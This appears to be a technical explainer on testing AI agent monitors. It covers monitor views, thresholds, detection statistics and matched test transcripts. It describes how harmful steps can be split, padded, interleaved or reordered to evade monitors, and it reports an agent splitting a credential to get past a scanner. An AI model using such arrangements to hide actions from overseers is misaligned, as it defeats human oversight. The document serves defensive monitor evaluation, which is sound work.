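# Testing AI agent monitors against buried, interleaved and split harmful steps

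## What a transcript monitor reads and how the arrangement of steps can mislead it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or paying bills. It reads the result of each action before continuing. Each run leaves a transcript, the ordered record of the instructions, the agent's actions, their results and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Agents produce far more transcripts than people can read, so developers use a monitor, a second model or program that reads some part of the transcript and scores how suspicious it is.

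Some of a monitor's mistakes come from how the steps are arranged in the transcript. It may catch a harmful act in a run of five steps but miss the same act in a run of two hundred, or miss it because the agent split it into two parts. Testing a monitor only on short transcripts with one obvious harmful act in each shows little about how well it works on long ones.

### The loop and its record

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program around the model builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something such as a shell command. If it returns a tool call, the program runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again with the full, extended prompt. This repeats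 until the model returns a final answer, and a single request can lead to hundreds of calls.

A step is one action and its result. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) presents a transcript as the user's message followed by steps, each a call and its output. Its 100 runs by security-testing agents had between 6 and 170 calls each, with a median of 38.5. Other papers, such as *When to Intervene?* (2026), use the word trajectory, or trace, for the transcript. In that paper, the record also includes the agent's reasoning if the system saves it.

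A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. Bolin calls this compaction. One item in the list is encrypted, and an outside program cannot read it. A monitor that read only the agent's current prompt would see a condensed history that wasn't written for monitoring, so whoever sets up the monitor should give it the log of the original steps.

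In a hypothetical case, a company's bookkeeping agent enters invoices, matches receipts and pays suppliers. Its instructions require a manager's approval before it sends more than $5,000 in total to any one outside recipient. In one run, the agent takes 200 routine steps and makes two payments of $3,000 to the same outside firm, at steps 60 and 150, without seeking approval. Neither payment exceeds $5,000, but the second brings the total to $6,000 and breaks the rule.

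### View, cadence and threshold

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) define a monitor by three components. The view is the part of the transcript that the monitor gets. The cadence is when the monitor must give a score, for instance after every action or only at the end of the run. The scoring function turns the view into a number, in their case from 1 to 10. A language model's answers vary between tries, so they average five scores for most of their monitors.

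The meaning of a monitor's score depends on its instructions. In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), the scale runs from 0 (certain that nothing warrants suspicion) to 100 (certain that the agent did something unacceptable), and 50 means complete uncertainty. A tester who read 50 as "moderately harmful" would misinterpret the results. Still, *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that whole-number scores from 1 to 10 worked significantly better than a yes-or-no verdict when few false alarms were allowed.

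To turn scores into alarms, someone has to choose a threshold. The monitor flags the run the first time a score reaches it:

first flag = the smallest t in C for which sₜ ≥ θ

Here C is the cadence, sₜ is the score at step t and θ is the threshold. If no score reaches θ, the monitor raises no flag. Suppose a monitor scores the bookkeeping run after every step and gives routine work a 1 or a 2, the first payment a 3 and the second a 7. With a threshold of 6, the first flag falls on step 150. With a threshold of 3, it falls on step 60, when the agent has paid out $3,000 and is still within its limit. With a threshold of 8, the monitor never flags the run. Pramod and colleagues also check whether the flag lands inside a harm window, which runs from the first harmful commitment until the agent carries out the harmful goal.

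### Before the action or after it

Some monitors judge a proposed action before it runs and can block it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in daily use. A classifier checks the riskier actions of the company's coding agent, and when it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a human takes over.

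Other monitors review what has already happened. The service described in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, so an action may be complete before the flag arrives, and stopping the conversation does not undo it. OpenAI also warns developers that a flag means the agent's actions need review and does not establish wrongdoing.

In the bookkeeping case, a gate with a record of the first payment could hold back the second. A review at the end of the run could find the same breach, but only after the money had left the account. The review does have more information, because it includes the result of every step and everything that followed, while a gate must judge step 150 before that step has a result.

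How often a monitor checks can blur the difference. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's own agents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the system's model-based reviewer checks internal coding work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier history. On that schedule, both $3,000 payments could go out between two checks.

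### What each view contains

At step 150, the moment of the breach, monitors with different views have quite different material in front of them.

| View | What the monitor gets at step 150 | Is the breach there to find? |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | One payment of $3,000 to an outside firm | No |
| Single step with the instructions | The payment and the $5,000 rule | No, since the earlier payment is missing |
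| Whole transcript so far | The rule, both payments and 148 routine steps | Yes, if the monitor connects two steps that lie 90 apart |
| Summary by recipient | A line giving $6,000 to this firm in two payments | Yes, if the summary also keeps the rule |
| Summary by type of work | A line reporting supplier payments, each under $5,000 | No, and the line is reassuring |

Real monitors fall between these rows. Caldwell and colleagues compared five views for a gate. The first contained only a fixed policy and the proposed call. The next three added the user's request, then the earlier calls, then summaries of their outputs, and the fifth was the full transcript. With only the policy and the proposed call, seven of the eight judge models caught almost none of the forbidden calls. When the user's request was added, the eight models caught between 60% and 94%. The limits in these tasks were written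 in the request, as the $5,000 rule is written in the bookkeeper's instructions, so a monitor that isn't given the request can't check a call against them.

Adding the history helped less than one might expect. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 94% of violations with the request alone and 84% with the full transcript, although a larger share of its alarms were correct with the transcript. But the tasks in *ScopeJudge* tempt agents into calls that immediately break a rule, such as touching a forbidden machine. The result may not apply to limits on a running total, where a monitor needs the earlier steps to detect a violation.

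A view can also leave out a whole type of content. The gate that Anthropic built receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the tool results. The prose might lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and the results might contain instructions that an outsider has planted. But if the bookkeeper's payment calls held only account numbers, and the firm's name appeared only in a lookup result, this gate could not identify who was getting the money.

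### Four ways the steps can lie

Splitting divides one harmful operation into steps that each look harmless. In the bookkeeping run, the transcript shows two payments of $3,000 instead of one of $6,000. The evidence of harm appears only when the steps are read together, so a monitor that sees one step at a time misses it.

Padding is harmless material before, after or around a harmful step. The two payments now make up about 1% of the 202 steps, so they are a small share of the text for a monitor that reads everything at once. A single-step monitor still reads the same text for each payment, but padding gives it 200 more chances to raise a false alarm, and an operator who tires of false alarms will raise the threshold.

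Interleaving puts harmless steps between the pieces of a split operation. Here 89 routine steps separate the two payments, so a monitor that reads the run in blocks of 50 steps will never have both in one block. Pramod and colleagues built 582 test transcripts this way, placing a harmless request in roughly half of the gaps between the harmful ones.

Reordering presents the same steps in another sequence. The payments might come at steps 3 and 4 or at steps 201 and 202, and a program that added up the amounts would get $6,000 either way. A language model that reads the transcript as text may well give the two versions different scores. Testers have to take care because some reorderings change the facts. For example, moving a manager's approval from before the second payment to an hour after it means the payment is no longer legitimate.

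### Who arranges the steps

A misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its user would not approve of, might arrange its steps so that a check that looks at one action at a time would pass them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar case from internal use, in which an automatic scanner blocked an agent and the agent then split up an access credential so that the scanner would not recognise it.

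A user with a harmful aim may also split the task into separate requests. In the cases that Pramod and colleagues study, the user makes three to thirteen requests (median seven), and the agent completes them without recognising the aim. A dishonest clerk could do the same to the bookkeeping agent by submitting two invoices instead of one.

Often nobody has arranged the steps on purpose. Two legitimate invoices from the same firm might arrive on different days, and the agent might pay each without checking the total. Anthropic counts honest mistakes and overeager help among the main reasons for dangerous actions, along with planted instructions and misalignment. It tuned its gate to the first two because those are what its own records contain. The transcript of a careless run could match that of a deliberate one step for step, so a monitor for the approval rule should flag both and leave the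 question of intent to whoever investigates.

OpenAI notes that agents now run for hours, days or even weeks, so a long task already contains the padding that could hide a harmful step. People also block fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The automatic gate blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not change with session length. Because these commands were obviously dangerous, the study does not show how well the gate would catch harm that no single command contains.

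### Recall, false-positive rate and AUC

Suppose a monitor scores seven bookkeeping runs. Three contain an unapproved breach of the limit and get 9, 7 and 4. The other four are harmless and get 6, 3, 2 and 1.

Recall is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. With the threshold at 7, the monitor flags two of the three harmful runs and none of the four harmless ones, for a recall of 67% and a false-positive rate of 0%. With the threshold at 4, it flags all three harmful runs and one of the harmless ones, so recall rises to 100% and the false-positive rate to 25%. Neither figure means much without the other, since a monitor that flags every run has 100% recall.

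AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Scoring at random gives an AUC of 0.5 on average. The seven runs make 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one harmful and one harmless run. The harmful run scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 4 and the harmless run scores 6, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

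A monitor can have a high AUC and still have poor recall at the low false-positive rate an operator will accept. Pramod and colleagues therefore also report recall with the false-positive rate held to 10% at most. On split requests, one model that judged each of the agent's messages alone had an AUC of 0.90 and a recall of 78%. When it could also see the conversation so far, it reached 0.95 and 94%. The single-message result is much better than the bookkeeping case would suggest, probably because some of the pieces in this benchmark are harmful on their own. In its worked example, the agent writes a phishing email and later sends stolen passwords to an outside address. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* instead measures the area only up to a false-positive rate of 20%, rescaled so that chance is 0.1. A reader used to ordinary AUC, where chance is 0.5, could easily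 misjudge these scores.

It also matters whether an error rate is measured per step or per run. Anthropic reports that its gate had a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless steps, and its errors were independent, a harmless run of 202 steps would have a better than even chance (1 − 0.996²⁰² ≈ 0.55) of at least one false alarm. When a gate raises a false alarm, the agent usually has to make one more attempt. If every flag instead sent the whole transcript to a human reader, people would have to review more than half of all harmless runs of that length.

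## How much any monitor could detect from what it is shown

When a monitor misses harm, either its model failed to detect the evidence or it was shown none. A better model helps only in the first case, so a tester needs to know the highest score any monitor could reach when shown the same information.

### The ceiling on balanced accuracy

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) compares monitors with the best score any monitor could get from what it is shown. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor lets pass. A monitor that flags everything, flags nothing or guesses at random gets 50%.

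Suppose that harmless transcripts, as the monitor sees them, follow a probability distribution P₀, and harmful ones a distribution P₁. Whatever goes on inside the monitor, it ends up flagging some set A of transcripts. Its recall is P₁(A), the probability that a harmful transcript falls in that set, and its false-positive rate is P₀(A). So:

balanced accuracy = ½ [P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₁(A) − P₀(A)]

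The total-variation distance, or TV, is the largest value that P₁(A) − P₀(A) can take for any choice of A. It is 0 if harmless and harmful transcripts look exactly alike, and 1 if no transcript could belong to both groups. No monitor can do better than this maximum, so:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

A monitor reaches the ceiling by flagging exactly those transcripts that are more probable under P₁ than under P₀. Random answers can't exceed this ceiling, because a monitor that randomises only averages the results of fixed rules. The inequality is classical, as Xu points out, but its use as a standard for judging monitors is new.

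By the same argument, a monitor's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.3 and an operator accepts false alarms on 2% of harmless runs, no monitor can catch more than 32% of harmful runs.

Nobody can calculate the total variation distance (TV) for real transcripts, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible transcript. But a test gives a lower limit: the monitor's recall minus its false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues measured 78% recall on single messages at a false-positive rate of at most 10%, so TV for that view of their benchmark is at least about 0.68, apart from sampling error. A low score doesn't give an upper limit, because the monitor may have failed to use some of the evidence it was shown.

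### What a narrower view removes

A monitor with a wider view can apply any rule that works on a narrower one by ignoring the extra material. It can also divide the transcripts in ways the narrower view doesn't allow. Narrowing the view can therefore lower TV or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

Suppose a tester pairs a harmful run of the bookkeeping agent with a harmless one and picks the firms at random. In the harmful run, one firm gets both $3,000 payments, while in the harmless run the second payment goes to a different firm. A monitor that sees only step 150 sees a $3,000 payment to an outside firm in both cases, so TV is 0 and the ceiling is 50%, whatever the model and however much it reasons. If the monitor sees the whole transcript and the rule, TV is 1, because one firm receives $6,000 only in the harmful run. A summary by recipient keeps TV at 1, and a summary by type of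 work reduces it to 0. If a summariser left out the recipients in a random 40% of runs, TV would be 0.6 and the ceiling 80%.

The ceiling depends heavily on which harmless runs are paired with the harmful ones. Suppose the tester instead compares the harmful runs with ordinary ones, of which only 30% contain a payment of at least $3,000. A monitor that is shown only the largest payment in each run then has a TV of 0.7 and a ceiling of 85%. It reaches that ceiling by flagging every run with a payment that large, although it has no information about whether the agent broke the rule. Its advantage would disappear if large payments became common in harmless runs.

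Showing a monitor less can still improve its score, because actual monitors fall short of the best score possible from what they are shown. Claude Opus 4.8 caught fewer violations after Caldwell and colleagues gave it the full transcript. The user's request was still in view, so the drop can't have come from a lower limit on what any monitor could detect.

### How far nine models fell below the ceiling

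To measure that shortfall, Xu built cases in which TV is known exactly. A customer of a shared service asks for one of their own details, such as a delivery address, and an assistant replies with a value. In harmful replies, the value belongs to another customer. The monitor reads the exchange and must approve or block it.

Each of the 40 kinds of detail has a pool of four interchangeable values. For each case, Xu draws two values from the pool and tosses a coin to decide which one belongs to the customer. The monitor sees a random, plausible value whether the reply is harmless or harmful, so TV is 0. To raise TV, Xu takes the wrong value from a different pool in a chosen share of the harmful cases, so a delivery address might be given as the blood type "O+". No value is in two pools, so TV equals that share.

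At TV = 0 all nine models scored at chance, the best possible result, and they still did when Xu put the same exchange into agent sessions of up to 64 turns. At TV = 1, where every leaked value is of the wrong kind, they averaged 60.9% and the best model reached 70%, while a 20-line program that checks whether the value is in the right pool scored 100%. Xu found no sign that more capable models came closer to the best possible score, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

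Xu also tested monitors with an extra instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the detail requested. For the seven models tested with and without it, the average at TV = 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to the ceiling. The average at TV = 0 stayed at chance (50.3% before, 49.2% after), as it must if those cases contain no evidence. Xu does not explain the remaining 16-point gap, some of which may be due to weaker ability.

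A monitor can also lack the background knowledge it needs to use the evidence. In a control condition, Xu always leaked the same value from the right pool. TV was again 1, because someone who knew which value to look for could have caught every leak. But the models could not identify that value from general knowledge, and they scored 49.8%. They needed to be told the value, which an instruction to look harder would not have supplied. A monitor is in the same position when an approval rule exists only in a company's handbook.

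Xu then gave the monitors the missing evidence. Six of the models averaged 68.2% when they received the customer's true value from the records, and all six scored 100% when they also received a rule telling them to compare the two values. Other monitors got a second run of the same request in which only the other customer's data had changed. They averaged 65.8% without a comparison rule and 90.0% with one. Asking the models to imagine the second run left them at 50.4%.

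The models could answer that they were unable to verify a case, but they did so in only 12.6% of the cases that were impossible to decide. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless replies. A tester who looked only at recall would have ranked Sonnet 4 highly, even though no monitor can do better than guess on these cases.

The models Xu names date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so current ones may use more of the evidence. The basic prompt also asked only a vague question, whether the session was safe to release, and the models had to reply within 40 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which left no room for reasoning. The 60.9% is therefore a poor guide to what a carefully instructed monitor would score today, but the result at TV = 0 doesn't depend on the model.

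### False alarms over many steps

For a monitor that judges each step alone, the cost of padding is the added chance of a false alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags a share p of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, it flags a harmless run of n steps with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the per-step false-alarm rate p is 0.5%, slightly above the rate of Anthropic's gate, the monitor flags 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of harmless 200-step runs. To keep false alarms to 2% of harmless runs, the per-step rate must be 1 − 0.98^(1/200), or about 0.01%.

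| Steps in the run | Harmless runs flagged at 0.5% per step | Rate per step that keeps this to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.20% |
| 50 | 22% | 0.04% |
| 200 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.002% |

The stricter rate, which the operator needs to allow for the 199 other steps, lowers recall. Suppose the scores of harmless steps follow a normal distribution, and a harmful step's score averages three standard deviations higher, with the same random variation. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per step, the threshold is 2.58 standard deviations above the harmless average, and the monitor catches the harmful step 66% of the time. At 0.01%, the threshold is 3.72, and the monitor catches the same step 24% of the time.

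False alarms are already common. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream transcript monitors were on safe runs. That share depends on how many of the tested runs are harmful, and it could be far higher in ordinary use if harmful runs are rarer there. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor that caught every harmful run and flagged 2% of the harmless ones would raise about 20 false alarms for each true one.

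### Weak signals scattered through a run

So far the monitor has flagged runs by their highest score. When harm is spread over many slightly suspicious steps, the scores together may contain evidence that the highest one alone doesn't. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) analyse how much the other scores can add.

Their model has n independent scores. In the harmless case, all of them come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the harmful case, a small fraction ε come from a normal distribution with mean μ instead. The task is to decide whether the run contains any shifted scores at all, without having to identify them. To see how rarity trades off against strength, Donoho and Jin write

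ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln n)

A larger β means fewer shifted scores, and a larger r means stronger ones. The detection boundary is the value of r that separates the possible from the impossible as n grows:

r = β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1

The best test makes almost no errors above the boundary once n is large enough, but no test does better than guessing below it. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) credits the statistician Yuri Ingster with first deriving this boundary.

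A very long run of 10,000 steps with β = 0.6 and r = 0.1 lies on the boundary. The formulas give about 40 harmful steps, each with its score shifted by 1.36 standard deviations. The highest of 10,000 harmless scores is typically about 3.8, and the 40 shifted scores seldom exceed that. Thresholding the highest score at a 5% false-positive rate detects only about 9% of such runs. Summing all the scores detects only about 13% at the same false-positive rate, because the harmful steps raise the sum by 40 × 1.36 ≈ 54, while its random variation has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100.

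Higher criticism, a method that Donoho and Jin developed from an idea of the statistician John Tukey, looks between these extremes. It counts how many scores are moderately high and compares the count with what chance would produce. In Tukey's illustration, a researcher runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would give 12.5. For each level α, let F(α) be the share of a run's scores above the cut-off that harmless scores exceed with probability α. The statistic is the largest standardised excess:

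HC = max over α of √n [F(α) − α] / √(α(1 − α))

If only 1% of harmless steps exceed a cut-off, about 100 of 10,000 harmless steps should exceed it. A count of 140 would be about four standard deviations too high, even if no single score was remarkable. Donoho and Jin prove that this test succeeds everywhere above the boundary, even if the tester doesn't know in advance how many harmful steps there are or how strong their signal is.

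On the boundary, a monitor has little evidence to use. In the example with 40 harmful steps, the most informative cut-off is 2μ, or 2.71 standard deviations. About 33 scores exceed it in a harmless run and about 37 in a harmful one, but chance moves the count by about 6 either way. The variance of the likelihood ratio limits the total variation distance between harmless and harmful runs to at most 0.57 in this example, so no test of these scores can have a balanced accuracy above 79%.

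The theory describes very large samples, but most transcripts are short. Donoho and Jin calculate that with 1,000 signals of 1.66 standard deviations among a million observations, the excess at the best cut-off averages about 2.8 standard deviations, while chance alone can produce a maximum of about 2.3. Detection is still uncertain in this case, even though it is well above the boundary, so the formula is not a reliable way to predict a monitor's recall on 200 steps.

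The theory does help in deciding which combination of scores to try. When β is at least ¾, which means about ten or fewer harmful steps in a run of 10,000, the highest score does as well as any other test in the limit. Higher criticism does better when the harmful steps are more numerous and weaker. Hall and Jin (2009) note in *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* that it can detect signals too weak and sparse for anyone to estimate reliably. The practical drawback is that an investigator might receive an alarm about a run with no particular step to examine.

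None of these methods can recover evidence that is missing from the scores. If a single-step monitor scores each $3,000 payment as routine, the shift is zero, and no combination of its scores will reveal the breach. The scores contain only part of the information in the transcript, so combining them cannot restore the TV lost in scoring.

### Signals that build up

Higher criticism ignores the order of the scores. If the scores rise at some point and stay high, as when an agent drifts from its task, a method that uses their order can raise the alarm during the run. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the standard method of this kind, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954 for quality control in factories. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys CUSUM and its successors.

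In a common form, the monitor keeps a running total W, which starts at 0, and updates it with each standardised score x:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

The allowance k makes the total, W, fall during harmless work, but W never goes below 0, so a long harmless stretch can't offset later suspicious scores. The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, k is set to 0.5. If every score from some step onwards is 1, W gains 0.5 a step and, starting from 0, reaches a threshold of 4 on the eighth step. About one harmless score in six is at least 1, so a monitor judging each step alone would have no reason to react. According to SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, a CUSUM detects a shift of this size after 9.93 observations on average, compared with 43.89 for a chart that judges each observation separately.

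The detection delay depends heavily on the strength of the signal. When false alarms are rare, Xie and colleagues approximate the delay as ln(L)/D, where L is the average number of harmless observations before a false alarm and D measures how different the two distributions are. For a shift of δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. If L is 10,000 steps, roughly 2% of harmless 200-step runs will trigger a false alarm. A shift of 1 then takes about 18 steps to detect, and a shift of 0.5 takes about 74. Halving the shift quadruples the delay, so the run may end before the monitor raises an alarm.

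Interleaving weakens a CUSUM in a different way. If a harmless step with a score of 0 follows each harmful step with a score of 1, a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 goes up by 0.5 and then back down by 0.5. Real scores vary, so the total would sometimes climb by chance, but it would have no steady upward trend. A smaller allowance would restore the trend, but it would also keep the total higher in harmless runs, so the operator would have to raise the threshold.

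*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) applied a CUSUM to agents that operate a desktop computer. The monitor combines six signals from each step, including the number of tokens the agent produces, phrases such as "going in circles" in its reasoning, and unexpected changes on the screen. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks. With false alarms limited to 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end. In a matched comparison, the full monitor caught 41% of failures, and a trigger based on token count alone caught 34%.

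These were ordinary failures with no sign of deception, so we can't infer from this result how well a CUSUM would catch harm. Failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones. Total tokens alone, measured after the fact, separated the two with an AUC of 0.80, and the full combination was not significantly better at 0.83. A test can therefore mislead if its harmful transcripts are longer than its harmless ones, because a monitor that accumulates scores can do well by measuring length.

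### Where independence fails

The ceiling of ½ + ½ TV holds however the steps relate to each other, because it treats the whole view as one observation. But the false-alarm formula and the basic versions of higher criticism and the CUSUM assume independent scores. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) note in *E-valuator* that scores along an agent's run are generally not independent. For example, a monitor that rereads the transcript after every step scores almost the same text each time. An agent may also repeat an action that the monitor misunderstands, such as paying a supplier with an odd name, and some tasks, such as security testing, look suspicious throughout.

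This dependence often reduces the share of harmless runs that trigger a false alarm. If the mistakes cluster in a few odd runs, a rate of 0.5% per step flags far fewer than 63% of harmless 200-step runs. The target of 0.01% per step keeps that share to at most 2% even if the mistakes don't cluster, because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step (200 × 0.01%). The target may be stricter than necessary, which would lower recall.

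Correlation between scores is a bigger problem for methods that combine them. If every pair of scores in the 10,000-step example had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the sum would rise from 100 to about 1,000, and the 54 points from the harmful steps would be only about a twentieth of that. Positive correlation between neighbouring scores makes a CUSUM raise more false alarms. For higher criticism, Hall and Jin (2008), in *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence*, find that short-range dependence hardly matters in large samples. Under strong dependence, the scores behave as if each large block of them held only one useful observation. With blocks of 100 steps, a run of 10,000 would contain about as much information as 100 independent scores.

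Xie and colleagues describe a corrected CUSUM that compares each observation with what would be expected given the earlier ones, but it requires a model of how harmless and harmful scores depend on earlier scores. That model would be hard to get for agent transcripts.

Sadhuka and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the whole run as the unit. Their method detects runs that will end in a wrong answer, and the same calibration works for detecting harmful runs. The tester takes a set of harmless runs, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold from those maxima, which already reflect any dependence between steps within a run. To be 95% confident that false alarms will affect at most 2% of harmless runs, the tester needs at least 149 harmless runs for calibration. With exactly 149, the threshold is the highest score in the whole set. The guarantee covers only runs drawn from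 the same population, so a threshold calibrated on 20-step transcripts has no guarantee at 200 steps.

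## Writing the requirements and building matched test transcripts

Before building test transcripts, a tester has to decide how a good monitor would respond to padding, splitting or reordering the steps. Each change needs its own requirement.

Padding a run with harmless steps should not hide a harm from the monitor. If a monitor flags the bookkeeping agent's two unapproved $3,000 payments in a run of ten steps, it should also flag them in a run of 202. The added steps must be unrelated to the harm. A manager's approval, for example, is a harmless step, but adding it before the second payment makes that payment legitimate, so the monitor should not flag it.

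Splitting an operation should not change the verdict on its total effect. The agent's limit applies to the total, so sending $6,000 to one firm without approval breaks it whether the money goes out in one payment, two or six. If the company instead required approval only for single payments above $5,000, splitting the $6,000 into two payments of $3,000 would bring it into compliance. The tester therefore needs the exact wording of the rule before splitting an operation.

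Swapping steps that do not depend on each other should change nothing. The hard part is establishing which steps those are.

### Which orders are equivalent

*FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026), a formal theory of agent workflows, gives a usable test for whether steps can be reordered. The tester lists everything each step reads and writes, including files, accounts and databases. Two steps are independent if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. If a step might write to something, the tester assumes it does, and treats two names that might refer to the same data as one. The tester then draws an arrow from each step to every later step that conflicts with it. Any order that respects all the arrows is equivalent to the original.

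Suppose the bookkeeping agent downloads an invoice (D) and files it (F), and also looks up a delivery date (L) and emails it to the warehouse (E). F needs the invoice from D, and E needs the date from L, but nothing else connects the four steps. They can run in six orders:

DFLE, DLFE, DLEF, LDFE, LDEF, LEDF

The other 18 orders put F before D or E before L. In general, two independent chains of m and n steps allow (m + n)! / (m! n!) orders. Two chains of ten steps allow 184,756, so a tester can try only a sample.

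Computer scientists treat the six orders as a single object, a Mazurkiewicz trace. *Resourceful Traces for Commuting Processes* (2025) defines it as a class of sequences that differ only by swaps of independent actions. For example, swapping F and L turns DFLE into DLFE, and swapping D and L then gives LDFE. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) calls a set of sequences "trace closed" if it contains either all or none of the orders in each such class. The reordering requirement is that the set of transcripts a monitor flags should be trace closed.

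The sequence of steps does matter in a retail task from *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), where an agent had to change both the delivery address and the items of an order. One agent edited the items first. The edit succeeded but changed the order's status, so the agent could no longer update the address. The read-and-write test would find this conflict because the item edit changes the status and the address update depends on it.

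The test can still miss a dependency that exists only in a rule. A company may require approval before payment, but if the payment system never consults the approval record, the two steps touch no common data and the test would treat them as independent. The tester has to add an arrow for every such rule that the monitor is supposed to enforce. The test can also be too strict. Two payments from the same account both change its balance, so the test doesn't allow swapping them even if the total stays the same. The tester loses some usable orders this way, but the strictness doesn't let in any wrong ones.

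Past runs can help identify which steps depend on others. In *De-Linearizing Agent Traces*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) infer these dependencies from successful runs of the same task by different models. In their example of setting up cloud servers, the agent first creates a private network. It must then create a security group before authorising it, and it can create a virtual switch before, between or after those two steps. Launching the servers requires both the switch and the authorised group, so there are three valid orders. If two steps appear in both orders across successful runs, they are probably independent. If they always appear in the same order, the logs don't show whether that order is necessary or just customary. *ParaAgent* (2026) makes this distinction explicit in its instructions for judging pairs of tool calls. A successful run may also have broken a rule, since a payment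 can go through before it is approved.

After swapping two steps, the tester has to check that the transcript still makes sense. Timestamps and running balances may need correcting, and the agent's written reasoning may refer to a step that now comes later. If the tester leaves these inconsistencies in, the monitor might react to them.

### Testing when nobody knows the right score

There is no reliable way to check whether a given transcript deserves a 6 or a 7 out of 10. Software engineers call this kind of difficulty the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids it by checking how the outputs for related inputs compare. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine the method with language models. It gives the example of a program that labels the mood of a sentence, which should give the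 same label to "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". If the labels differ, the tester knows something is wrong with the program without having to know which label is correct.

The tester picks a source input, transforms it into a follow-up input, runs the system on both and checks the expected relation. For a monitor, let f(x) be 1 if it flags transcript x and 0 if it does not. The three requirements become:

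f(x with padding) ≥ f(x), if x is harmful

f(x with an operation split) = f(x)

f(x in an equivalent order) = f(x)

A monitor based on a language model may break these relations by chance. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven models reworded, reordered and lengthened versions of 19 science problems, along with an unchanged copy of each to measure random variation. The most stable model's answer quality stayed nearly constant in 79.6% of cases, and larger models were not reliably more stable. These models were solving problems rather than monitoring agents, but a test of a monitor needs unchanged copies for the same reason.

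The relations aren't enough on their own, because a monitor that never flags anything satisfies all of them. A tester also needs transcripts known to be harmful or harmless.

### Building the pairs

A matched pair is two transcripts that are identical except for the harmful part. The tester starts with a harmful transcript and changes as little as possible to remove the harm. In the bookkeeping case, only the recipient of the second payment needs to change, and the tester picks the firms at random so that no name becomes a sign of harm. The tester could instead make the payment legitimate by adding an approval. The harmful version would then also need an approval for an unrelated payment, or the monitor could succeed just by searching for the word "approved".

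Padding should come from real harmless runs of the same kind of agent, and both transcripts in a pair should get the same padding in the same places. Pramod and colleagues inserted harmless requests only into their harmful transcripts. This also changed the difference in length between the harmful and harmless transcripts, which could help or hurt a monitor that is sensitive to length.

The tester should then vary one factor at a time. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, does this with changes to an agent's prompt, tools or model, so that the tester can tell which change caused a difference. An edit to a transcript can easily change two factors at once. For example, putting 190 harmless steps in front of a harmful one makes the transcript longer and also moves the harm to the end. To separate the two effects, the tester can hold the length at 200 steps and place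 the harm near the start, in the middle and near the end, then keep its relative position fixed and vary the length. If the harm has two pieces, both should move together so that the gap between them stays the same.

The tester must set the threshold using harmless transcripts that are not in the test. Using one threshold for all lengths shows how a monitor already in use will perform when runs get longer. Setting a new threshold for each length keeps the false-positive rate roughly constant, so the test isolates the loss of recall. Either choice is reasonable if the tester makes it before seeing the results.

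### A worked example

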